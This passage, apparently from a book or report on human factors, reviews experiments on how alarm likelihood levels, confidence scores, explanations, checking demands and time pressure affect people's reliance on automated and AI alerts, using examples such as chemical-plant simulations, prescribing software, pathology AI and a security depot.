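| Red alarms answered | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber warnings answered | None shown | None shown | 12 of 18 |
| Yellow warnings answered | None shown | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty containers repaired (estimate) | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions in total (estimate) | 35 | 23 | 18 |

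The experiment confirmed that students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. Nearly all the benefit came from fewer needless repairs. The small differences in missed faults could easily have been due to chance.

The fourth level should not have helped an ideal decision-maker. Both kinds of mistake lost students the same number of points, so a repair was worthwhile only if the alert had more than a 50% chance of being true. The amber warnings had exactly a 50% chance, so repairing and ignoring were equally good. Students with either three or four levels could have kept their mistakes to about 18 by answering every red alarm and ignoring the rest. Those with four levels came close to this, while those with three made needless repairs in response to weak yellow warnings.

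The experimenters suggested that the fourth level may have helped only because students treated yellow like green and amber like red, reducing the four levels to two. If so, a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well, but this experiment didn't test one.

Performance on the ordering task was the same with all three systems. In the earlier experiment, the three-level system had improved performance, perhaps because users of the two-level system in that study answered more alarms and so had more time to save. The evidence that likelihood alerts free attention is therefore weaker than the evidence that they help users avoid needless responses.

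Students did treat the top level as a trigger, answering every red alarm, including the two or so that were false. That was the right policy here because they couldn't check the alarms, but people who can check alarms might also stop doing so at the top level.

The bottom level is a greater worry when misses do serious harm. With three levels, about 15 of the 29 faults the system caught produced only a yellow warning, and students answered fewer than a quarter of those warnings. In the depot example where a burglary cost five times as much as a wasted patrol, a guard who couldn't check should have acted on any alert with more than a 16.7% chance of being true. Even the yellow warnings in the four-level system, which had an 18% chance of being true, would have met that standard. A designer who adds levels therefore needs to tell people what to do at each one, or they may assume that less likely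 alerts are safe to ignore.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

A percentage is useful as a likelihood alert with a hundred levels only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the alerts marked "70%" turn out to be true. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that rank cases well but aren't calibrated, and a designer can easily display these scores as percentages anyway.

A score that is calibrated in one place can also be wrong in another. Suppose the depot's model learned its probabilities at the busy depot, where 10% of clips show an intruder, and the owner installs it at the quiet one, where 1% do. If intruders and harmless visitors look the same at both sites, the probability has to change with the base rate *b*:

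$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{b_{\text{new}}/(1-b_{\text{new}})}{b_{\text{old}}/(1-b_{\text{old}})}$$

The last fraction is 1/11, so an alert marked "70%" has only a 17.5% chance of being true at the quiet depot. If a check costs 10 in the earlier cost model, a guard who believed the label would send a car at once, but one who knew the real figure would check first.

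The score may also measure something other than what the guard needs to know. A model could correctly detect a person at the fence with 99% confidence when that person is a member of the track crew. The guard can learn little from a high "person" score about whether the person is an intruder. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) discusses a similar case, software that labels a student's essay "AI content: 87%". The figure looks precise and may anchor a teacher's judgement before they have read the essay closely. A teacher could also reasonably read it as meaning either that 87% of the text came from an AI or that there is an 87% chance that some of it did.

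Even calibrated confidence labels may not help much. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students a vehicle-selection task similar to Gegoff and colleagues'. The system's advice was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they learned beforehand, correctly, that advice with these labels was right 90% and 60% of the time.

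The labels changed what students did, but not how well they did overall. Students accepted 91% of correct advice marked "highly confident" and 87% of correct advice marked "somewhat confident". They rejected 64% of wrong advice marked "highly confident" and 74% of wrong advice marked "somewhat confident". The labels therefore made them more careful with "somewhat confident" advice and less careful with "highly confident" advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. These rates imply that students were right on about 88% of the "highly confident" missions. They could have reached 90% by always accepting the advice.

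Tatasciore and colleagues describe mixed results elsewhere. In a later icing experiment, pilots who saw continually updated confidence information were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. Like the students with four alarm levels, they seem to have reduced a graded signal to a choice between two responses. In other experiments, where people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, neither percentages nor odds improved their use of an aid.

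Telling people about the aid's typical errors may be a useful alternative to scoring each alert. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants looked for mines with an automated recognition system. When the system raised more false alarms, participants who didn't know its false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common, while those who knew the rate hardly changed how they responded. Telling a new guard at the depot that "about one in seven of these alerts is an intruder" might help more than showing a different percentage on every alert.

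### Advice labelled as AI or well tested

"Confidence" can also mean how much testing a system has had. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the word this way in an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The experiment compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

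Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. High-confidence advisers had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, while low-confidence ones were still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

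The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time with high-confidence advisers and 4.6% with low-confidence ones. They changed them about as often when the adviser was an AI (6.5%) as when it was a human (6.1%). The public changed their answers more often, but neither the confidence label nor the AI or human label had a clear effect on them.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible, since it ought to be more accurate. But the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random, so the label did not indicate its accuracy. The cadets' behaviour also shows that a designer can increase compliance by describing a system as thoroughly tested, even if its alerts are no better.

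The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the subset of these rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between participants.

Military training may explain some of that gap, but the groups differed in other ways. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

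They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds. That would make excessive doubt far more common than excessive trust, but the figure is probably misleading because the analysis counted advice as followed only if a participant switched answers. The analysis seems to include many people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, since its 516 cadet rounds are close to the expected total of easier rounds with an AI adviser (236 × 5 × 0.44, or about 519).

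### Saying less in a spoken alert

Shortening an alert saves time, but the listener has to fill in what is missing. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested this with 114 people and a simulation called DroneWorld. Participants watched 24 changing numbers showing the state of four delivery drones, and clicked on any number that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing described some of the problems to come.

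One group heard full alerts, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. When the assistant ran out of speaking time, it only beeped. The other group's assistant planned its alerts around what the briefing had covered. If a participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant might say only "battery low" and use the time saved for another alert.

People understood the short alerts well. Their first click was correct after 92.7% of them, compared with the 29.0% expected from the words alone. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem the alert referred to in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for full alerts from the same assistant. Short alerts took about 1.7 seconds to say, while full alerts took 2.8. People needed more time to think after a short alert ended, but they still reached the right number about half a second sooner.

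The group with the planning assistant caught 85.8% of problems overall, compared with 78.5% for the group with full alerts. Most of the gain came in scenes where the briefing had covered few of the problems. The planning assistant announced 94.1% of the problems that participants had not been told about, while the full-alert assistant announced 38.3%. It also announced most of the problems that arose late in a scene, when the full-alert assistant had run out of speaking time. Das and colleagues therefore credit the whole strategy, including the choice and timing of alerts, not just the shorter wording.

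Both assistants gave only true alerts, and the experiment measured whether people detected problems and understood alerts, so it can't show whether short alerts make people better or worse at resisting false ones. Participants used their own knowledge to work out which problem an alert meant, but they never had to judge whether that problem was real. They also acted on nearly three in ten alerts before the assistant had finished speaking, which helps when every alert is true but may be a weakness when some are false.

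Short alerts also depend on correct assumptions about what the listener already knows. In DroneWorld, the briefing guaranteed that these assumptions held. A guard who missed the handover would get less help from "north fence again", and one who expected the track crew might relax on hearing it even if someone else was at the fence.

### Explanations and images

An explanation can help someone find the flaw in a wrong alert, but it can also make the alert more convincing. In the vehicle-selection experiment with confidence labels, every student completed half the missions with a fuller explanation of the advice. Tables and bar graphs showed which factors the system had used and how it had scored each vehicle. If the system had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the graph.

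The fuller explanation raised students' acceptance of correct advice from 86% to 91%. Their rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%, although the evidence of the error was on the screen. They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the system more. The explanation was worth having, since overall accuracy rose. However, an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues cite found that more explanation made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

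An explanation helps people reject a wrong alert only if it tends to look different when the alert is wrong. In terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after looking} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of seeing this if the alert is true}}{\text{chance of seeing this if it is false}}$$

At the quiet depot, about 15% of alerts are true. Suppose the software draws a box around the part of the image that set off the alert, and the box surrounds a human shape in 95% of true alerts and 90% of false ones. Seeing a human shape in the box should raise a guard's estimate of the chance that the alert is true only from 15% to 16%, though the box may make the alert feel much more certain. Suppose a longer clip also shows someone climbing the fence in 60% of true alerts and 2% of false ones. Seeing someone climb should raise the estimate to about 85%.

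Attaching the original image is not enough if people look at it with the system's answer already in mind. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These were the shares of mammograms that they rated correctly:

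| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist could see the image and was trained to read it. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions were simulated and had a high error rate, so the figures may not apply in a working clinic. The review also raises the concern that fluent, confident language from generative AI could make people even more likely to accept wrong outputs, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

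Images are most likely to help when they show something that the model didn't use and that the operator can interpret quickly. A close-up of the shape at the fence may contain the same shadow that misled the model. A wider view, a few seconds of earlier video or a second camera could show the high-visibility jacket, the open work gate or the fox.

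## Setting how much checking an alert requires

When Ben sees "Person at north fence", the view from the next camera may already be open beside the message, or he may have to walk to another desk, log in and search for the clip. The designer controls how many steps a check involves, how long it takes and how hard the result is to interpret. The designer can also stop Ben from sending the car until he has looked. These choices set the alert's *verification demand*.

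Experiments only partly support the cost model's prediction that people will check alerts when checking is quick, and obey or ignore them when it is slow. The prediction follows from the fact that, in the model, a quicker check is worth making on a wider range of alerts. People's other work at the time seems to matter at least as much as how long the check takes.

### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

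*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in total. All four used the same five PPVs and the chemical-plant task from the section on thresholds, in which people order chemicals while responding to a red or green quality light. The detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones, and the share of faulty containers ranged from 5% to 81%.

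The experiments differed in whether people could check an alarm, how long that took and how much other work they had. The last four columns show the most common response to an alarm:

| People | Time to check | Other tasks | PPV 10% | PPV 50% | PPV 70% | PPV 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | One | Ignore | Mixed | Obey | Obey |
| 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Check | Check | Check | Obey |
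| 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Check | Check | Check | Obey |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignore | Check | Obey | Obey |

The first experiment appears to be the one Wiczorek and Manzey reported in 2010. Its individual results show that people responded quite differently from one another at low PPVs, which the average response rates hid. Of the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Of the 21 people for whom more than half were true, 16 answered nearly every alarm.

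In the second experiment, people could open an image that always correctly showed whether the container was faulty. To see it, they had to pick the container from a menu and wait two seconds, and they could not order chemicals in the meantime. If they did nothing within five seconds of an alarm, the container passed.

When people could make this check, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 people in the two groups with the lowest PPVs, only two ignored more than half the alarms by the second half of the experiment, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Even at a PPV of 90%, only four or five of the 16 people obeyed nearly every alarm without checking it.

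People whose alarm had a PPV of 10% checked almost everything. The experimenters had expected the most checking at a PPV of 50% and the least at the extremes, because an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten is as predictable as one that is right nine times in ten. But participants would accept a 10% risk of a needless repair and not a 10% risk of missing a fault, although they lost two points for either mistake. The story about running a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, as the cancer story did in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to accept a mistake they made by following a system than one they made by ignoring it.

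They call this behaviour "over-checking", because it takes time from other work. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, people filled about 14 fewer orders per 100 containers than the same groups in the first experiment, and so lost about 21 points. Turning a wrong decision into a right one was worth four points, which allows a rough estimate of whether the checks were worth that loss. With a PPV of 30%, ignoring all of the 47 or so alarms would have been right 70% of the time, and people who could check were right 95% of the time, a gain of about 47 points. With a PPV of 10%, checking raised accuracy from 90% to 98% on about 42 alarms, a gain of about 13 points. People were therefore probably checking too much at 10%, but not at 30%. If a missed fault had been worse than a needless repair, as it would be in most real plants, checking could easily have been worthwhile at 10% too.

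### A longer check and a busier operator

In the third experiment, each check took longer, about 14 seconds, because people had to look up both the temperature and the pressure. Every group checked slightly less, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of the 60 people ignored more than 80% of the alarms. People cut back more on checking green lights.

The fourth experiment went back to the eight-second check but added the task of replacing the plant's coolant, which meant opening and closing valves in the right order and took at least 40 seconds each time. People now obeyed most alarms without checking them at PPVs of 70% and 90%, and ignored most of them at 10%. They also trusted green lights more. When 93% of green lights were correct, they checked about 9% of them, compared with about 40% in the second experiment.

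The difference between these two experiments is surprising, because both changes increased the points people gave up for each check by about the same factor. The longer check took 1.75 times as long. The coolant task made each second about 1.8 times as valuable, since people with three tasks earned about 163 points from their other work per 100 containers, compared with about 92 in the second experiment. If people had been weighing the time a check took against the points they could earn in that time, they should have cut back on checks about equally in both experiments.

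Competing work seems to discourage checking more than a moderately longer check does. A tank waiting for its next valve may remind people of what they are neglecting, while six extra seconds are easy to overlook. However, each group in these two experiments had only 12 people, and the comparison is across experiments with different participants. A five-minute check might also have deterred people, even without an extra task.

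Unlike several experiments described earlier, none of these four showed that false alarms made people distrust green lights. In the first, everyone whose green lights were at least 86% correct passed nearly all the containers that got a green light, however unreliable their alarms were. But the groups with the least reliable alarms also had the most reliable green lights, because few of their containers were faulty. The experimenters did not design the study to separate the effects of alarm reliability and green-light reliability.

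### Why worse alarms led to better decisions

When people could check alarms in eight seconds, they made better decisions about the less reliable ones. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10% and 95% at 30%, but only 82% at 70% and 87% at 90%. The reason is that a check was always right, while an alarm obeyed unchecked was right only as often as the PPV. If people check a share *c* of alarms, obey a share *o* and ignore a share *i*, then:

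$$\text{share of right decisions} = c + o \times PPV + i \times (1-PPV)$$

Suppose checking an alarm always shows whether it is true. If 10% of alarms are true (a PPV of 10%), operators who check 85% of alarms and ignore the rest respond correctly 98.5% of the time. If the PPV is 70%, operators who check half the alarms and act on the other half without checking respond correctly 85% of the time.

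At a PPV of 90%, people would have been right slightly more often if they had obeyed every alarm. They may have failed to respond to some alarms within the five seconds allowed.

The good results depended on people having time to check nearly every alarm against perfect information, so they don't show that worse alarms are safer. The share of right decisions is also a misleading measure when most alarms are false. In the fourth experiment, that share was again highest at a PPV of 10%, even though people ignored most of the alarms. Someone who ignored all 42 alarms in that group would have been right about 38 of them but missed all four faults that the system had detected.

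### When to automate or require a response

Manzey and colleagues' practical advice depends on whether operators can check an alarm. If operators cannot check and more than half the alarms are true, the researchers recommend automating the response, since people would obey nearly every alarm anyway. If operators cannot check and most alarms are false, but a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, the organisation should require operators to respond to every alarm. It should also have them monitor the raw readings whenever the absence of an alarm is not a reliable enough sign that nothing is wrong. If operators can check, checking should be easy and their workload moderate.

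The 50% dividing line comes from an experiment in which both mistakes were equally bad. At the depot, where a miss is worse than a needless patrol, acting on an alert becomes better than ignoring it at a much lower PPV. A PPV above 50% also isn't enough to decide whether to automate the response. At the busy depot, a gate that locked automatically on every alert would lock by mistake one time in three.

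Repairs in the experiments also took only a couple of clicks. The experimenters acknowledge that responding to a real alarm usually takes much more work, so they may have overestimated how readily operators obey alarms with a high PPV. Real checks are rarely perfect, and operators often face several related alarms at once.

### Prescribers who looked in the wrong place

In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, and found automation bias even when people had only one task. In those cases, people were typically diagnosing rather than monitoring, and the output was complex to verify. The plant experiments, by contrast, suggest that people check conscientiously until other tasks get in the way, and human-factors researchers had mostly held that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell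 and Coiera suggested that designers reduce the mental load of the decision.

The two views may conflict less than they seem to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* tied complacency to competing tasks. People may stop monitoring because they are busy, but accept a diagnosis because it is hard to question. The review's evidence was also weak, since studies reported automation bias in very different ways and few tested it statistically against a group without the aid.

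A later experiment gave people only one task and as much time as they wanted. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe drugs for invented patients. Each scenario listed three or eight drugs, one of which could seriously harm the patient. The prescribing software included a standard drug reference with enough information to identify the problem. The researchers told the students that the alerts could be wrong, showed them how to use the reference, and told them to trust the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

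Every student worked through some scenarios without alerts, some with correct alerts and some with wrong alerts. In the scenarios with wrong alerts, the software flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 47% | 8% | 77% |
| Share of time spent reading references, if they opened any | 34% | 18% | 27% |

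When alerts were wrong, students were a third as likely to open the reference they needed. Their reading time fell less, from 34% to 27%, and they opened the reference for the wrongly flagged drug in 49% of cases. The false alert seems to have redirected their checking as well as reduced it. Students who checked every alert could still miss the real danger, because nothing prompted them to look at the other drugs.

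The students followed 65% of the false alerts by leaving out a safe drug. They left out the dangerous drug in about 92% of the scenarios with correct alerts. Both figures are close to those for Skitka's students, who used a cockpit aid.

Students who opened the reference for a wrongly flagged drug still followed the alert 46% of the time, compared with 83% for those who did not open it. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that checking less caused more errors. But students chose whether to look, and those who already doubted an alert had more reason to open the reference. This may explain some of the gap, so requiring everyone to open it might not reduce the error rate to 46%.

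The experimenters suggest that the students who opened the reference and still made mistakes did not fully process what they read. That probably explains some of the errors. But without alerts, 35% of the students who opened the reference for the dangerous drug still prescribed it. No alert had misled them, so some must have found it hard to connect the reference with the patient's history.

### Steps, time and mental difficulty

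Several differences could explain why people in the plant checked so much more effectively than the prescribers:

| | Plant, 8-second check | Plant, 14-second check | Prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Choose a container and look at an image | Do this for temperature and pressure | Open a drug's reference and compare it with the patient's details |
| Time | 8 seconds | 14 seconds | No limit; scenarios typically took about 3 to 5 minutes |
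| Interpreting the result | One clear reading | Two clear readings | Several facts to combine |
| Other tasks at the same time | Ordering chemicals | Ordering chemicals | None |

The number of steps in a check does not explain much about how often people do it. The longer plant check had about twice as many steps as the shorter one, and people still used it for most alarms. Students opened the drug reference for a wrongly flagged drug only about half the time, even though it was easy to open.

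Time is not a convincing explanation either, since the prescribers had no deadline and the plant operators did. It could still matter indirectly, because the prescribers may have been trying to limit their total work. In scenarios with eight drugs, they had more to read but spent a smaller share of their time on references (20%, compared with 34% in scenarios with three). Yet they were no less likely to open the relevant reference, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first report on the same experiment, found that neither complexity nor interruptions changed the number of automation-bias errors.

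Mental difficulty is a better explanation, especially for mistakes people made after looking. A plant operator who opened the image had the answer, while a prescriber who opened the reference still had to read about a drug and notice which of the patient's illnesses, allergies or test results made it dangerous. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a related effect in a shape-classification task. When the task was difficult, participants were more likely to seek the automated aid's help and were more influenced by it.

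In a separate analysis of their experiment, Lyell and colleagues report that students who failed to notice the dangerous drug had experienced less mental load than those who caught it. There was no such difference for errors caused by following false alerts. This suggests that difficulty doesn't cause errors simply by overloading people. The students who missed the drug may have avoided the load by doing less of the work, so a hard check can lead to errors even if the person seems relaxed.

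The experiments also differed in what people knew about the aid. The plant operators had practised with the detector and then seen its exact error figures. The prescribers had watched a demonstration of one correct alert and were told that alerts could be wrong. This may explain some of the difference in how often people checked.

The results suggest that competing tasks mainly affect whether people start a check, while mental difficulty affects whether the check helps. An experiment would have to vary both in the same task to test this. The difference matters a lot for design. At the depot, a button that opens the neighbouring camera reduces the number of steps, but if the picture is a blurred thermal image, Ben could look at it every time and still send the car out for a fox.

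### What time pressure does

A deadline can make a person skip or rush the check. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested this in two experiments where people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray of each bag. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and others had a less reliable one.

In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and time pressure made their decisions worse whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection but before the final decision, and time pressure worsened decisions only for people without an aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

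Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each bag people looked at. The 45 novices uncovered each image by moving a small window with the mouse, and had 5 or 10 seconds per bag. When they had an aid, it gave its advice first and was right 85% of the time. People with less time detected threats less well, even with the aid, and uncovered less of each bag that contained no threat. The aid made performance slightly worse overall, apparently because it was no better than the people using it.

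The experimental task was artificial in ways that could exaggerate the harm. Half the bags contained a gun or a knife. The experimenters also counted a failure to answer in time as a decision that the bag was safe, so a careful but slow search could count as a miss.

Time pressure has also improved results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better. If the aid is more accurate than the person, a deadline that leads the person to treat its advice as a trigger for action can raise accuracy. But the person then adds little, and the aid's errors go uncorrected.

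### Pathologists overruled by wrong advice

Most of these participants were students or novices. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 trained pathology staff. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a ten-second limit. The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half the images and much less accurate on the rest.

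The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above 25%, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But more judgements moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side with the AI's advice (38 of 560, or 7%) than moved from the wrong side to the right one (29).

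The 7% figure is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong. It is therefore lower than the chance that an expert who starts with a correct answer will follow wrong advice. If only 112 of the judgements had combined wrong advice with a correct first answer, the experts would have followed the wrong advice in about a third of those cases. However, these estimates vary a lot even without AI, so some experts might have changed a correct answer to a wrong one simply on seeing the image again. The study had no group that made both estimates without AI.

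The AI overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in each case. The resulting errors were larger under the limit, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that time pressure makes the mistakes worse.

The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. To measure this, the researchers compared the first estimate *B*, the AI's estimate *P* and the final estimate *A*:

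$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|A-B|}{|A-P|+|A-B|}$$

An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI suggest 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5 for reliance. The average score was 0.49 without the time limit and 0.55 with it. But the formula ignores the direction of the change, so an expert who moved away from the AI's 60%, from 40% to 30%, would still score 0.25. Ordinary variation between the two rounds therefore also counts as reliance.

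*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same judgements from the same 28 people, so its 7% figure is not an independent result. In a regression that takes direction into account, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or more confidence in their unaided estimates, and more if they felt more confident while using it.

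The researchers call this influence "anchoring", a bias towards the first figure a person sees. It could also be sensible, since the paper notes that giving good, independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. But the experts could not easily tell which half of the images the AI had judged well. To check its figure, they had to redo the estimate themselves, and a time limit leaves less opportunity for that.

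### Getting people to check

The luggage experiments offer some support for having people judge a case before they see the output. When the advice came second, the aid protected people from the effect of time pressure. But each order was tested in a separate experiment, and even when the advice came second, people mostly did worse than the aid alone. The judgement probably also has to be recent, because the AI still influenced the pathologists even though they had assessed every image without help two weeks earlier.

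Judging first requires someone to inspect every case in full, so the aid can improve decisions but cannot save inspection time. This makes little sense for a system meant to tell people where to look, since the depot's guards cannot watch 10,000 clips before the model flags 585 of them. The software could still show Ben the flagged clip for a few seconds before adding the label "Person". He could then form his own view of the picture, though he would already know that something had triggered an alert.

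A confirmation step takes less effort, but a click does not prove that anyone has checked. The drug alert that only required a response did no better than a passive one, and many clinicians in the suicide-screening trial clicked to say they would assess a patient but recorded no assessment. A better step would require information that people can get only from the evidence. For example, Ben might have to select what the person at the fence was wearing before he could send a car. Accepting and rejecting the alert should take about the same effort. Beck and colleagues' participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to type a correction to reject one, as one would expect if agreeing is the quickest way to finish.

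Required checks also delay responses to true alerts. If an intruder reaches the fuel store while Ben is completing a form about clothing, the check has caused the loss it was meant to prevent. A required check is easiest to justify when acting on a false alert does serious harm and a short delay does little harm.

People can learn in training how a system fails before they depend on it. The plant operators' practice with a fallible detector may partly explain why they checked so much, but every group had that practice, so the experiments cannot isolate its effect. Skitka's training on automation errors reduced the number of wrong directives people followed, but not the number of events they missed.

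*Check the box!* describes an experiment on AI-based personnel selection that compared a warning about system errors with an instruction that participants were responsible for the decision. The software arranged the information in levels, and the researchers measured how much of it people examined in the first task:

| | No special instruction | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
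| People | 28 | 33 | 32 |
| Seconds on second-level pages | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Seconds on second-level details | 48 | 74 | 55 |
| Clicks on second-level details | 12 | 22 | 15 |
| Seconds on third-level pages | 27 | 36 | 24 |

People who were warned looked at more of the details but spent much less time on the main second-level pages. They may have searched more selectively, or just moved around more. Telling people they were responsible made little difference to most measures. Individuals varied so widely within each group that these averages are weak evidence, and time and clicks do not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

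Goddard and colleagues list training and an emphasis on users' accountability among the things that can reduce automation bias. Telling users "you are responsible" may be too vague to have much effect. Specific consequences could have more, but they can push people towards whichever response is easier to defend, as with the guard whose manager investigates only burglaries. It would be fairer to review a sample of alerts that includes correct and incorrect decisions both to act and to dismiss, though someone would have to spend time establishing what had happened.

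Lyell and colleagues note that attempts to reduce automation bias have had little success, including prompts to verify the output. A prompt such as "Have you considered other explanations?" doesn't make the drug reference easier to interpret or give a busy operator more time. It also adds another message to dismiss, as approval prompts do.

Changing how people check alerts may be more effective than urging them to be careful. The prescribing software could show the line of the drug reference that conflicts with the patient's record, with a link to the full page. This would make it quicker and easier to confirm correct alerts and reject wrong ones. It would not help with dangers the system missed, so someone would still need to check a few prescriptions that produced no alert.

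At the depot, the software could open the second camera automatically and show the list of night crews beside it. Even then, checking all 585 alerts would take 78 minutes at eight seconds each, or more than two and a quarter hours at 14 seconds each. Ana might manage that on a quiet shift. If the owner also asked her to answer the phones and open the gates for deliveries, the plant experiments suggest that she would start skipping checks, even though the alert and the camera had not changed.

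## Limiting the number of alerts and approval requests

Suppose the depot's owner adds cameras until Ana gets 60 alerts an hour, each of which takes 90 seconds to check. Checking an hour's alerts would take 90 minutes. Even if she did nothing else, Ana could check only 40 an hour, so at least a third would go unchecked however willing she was. If phones and gates took up half her time, she could check only 20.

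For *N* alerts an hour, *s* seconds per check and a share *a* of the operator's time free for checking, the largest share of alerts they can check is:

$$\frac{3600\,a}{N\,s}$$

A result above 1 means Ana has time to check every alert. Otherwise, she has to obey or ignore the alerts she can't check. If 12 of the 60 alerts are true and the unchecked third is a random sample, it contains on average 4 intruders and 16 false alarms. She can either miss the intruders or send 16 needless patrols, and training her to check carefully won't give her another option.

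The owner can reduce the work in several ways:

| Change | Checking per hour | Share checked, whole hour free | Share checked, half the hour free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 minutes | 67% | 33% |
| Halve the false alerts, leaving 36 alerts | 54 minutes | 100% | 56% |
| Group alerts in threes, at two minutes a group | 40 minutes | 100% | 75% |
| Shorten each check to 45 seconds | 45 minutes | 100% | 67% |

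The second row assumes that the owner can remove false alerts without losing true ones, which a stricter threshold alone rarely achieves.

Alerts may still have to wait when the work fits into the hour. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time, the average wait before a check begins is:

$$\frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

Here *ρ* is the share of the operator's time spent checking alerts. If Ana has the whole hour free for checking, halving the false alerts leaves her busy 90% of the time, and an alert waits almost seven minutes on average. Grouping cuts the wait to two minutes, and shorter checks cut it to just over one. A thief could easily be gone in seven minutes, so an operator who has to respond quickly needs a good deal of spare time.

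### Where the alarm-rate targets come from

Process plants have had numerical targets for alarm rates for decades. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, treats an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one per minute as very likely to be unacceptable. The ISA-18.2 standard also suggests about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator, and says an operator can manage at most about two over the long run. Atkinson gives the industry average as two to four, well above either document's preferred figure.

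The targets have less evidence behind them than their status suggests. EEMUA 191 is based largely on a 1997 report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, whose inspectors may look for signs that a plant follows the guide. Atkinson traces another measure from the same report, a score for how useful operators find their alarms. The 1997 report called the score's weightings "fairly arbitrary". The guide's first edition left out that warning and suggested a target, though it said the target came from industrial experience and not from theory. By the third edition, that caveat was also gone, but the target remained.

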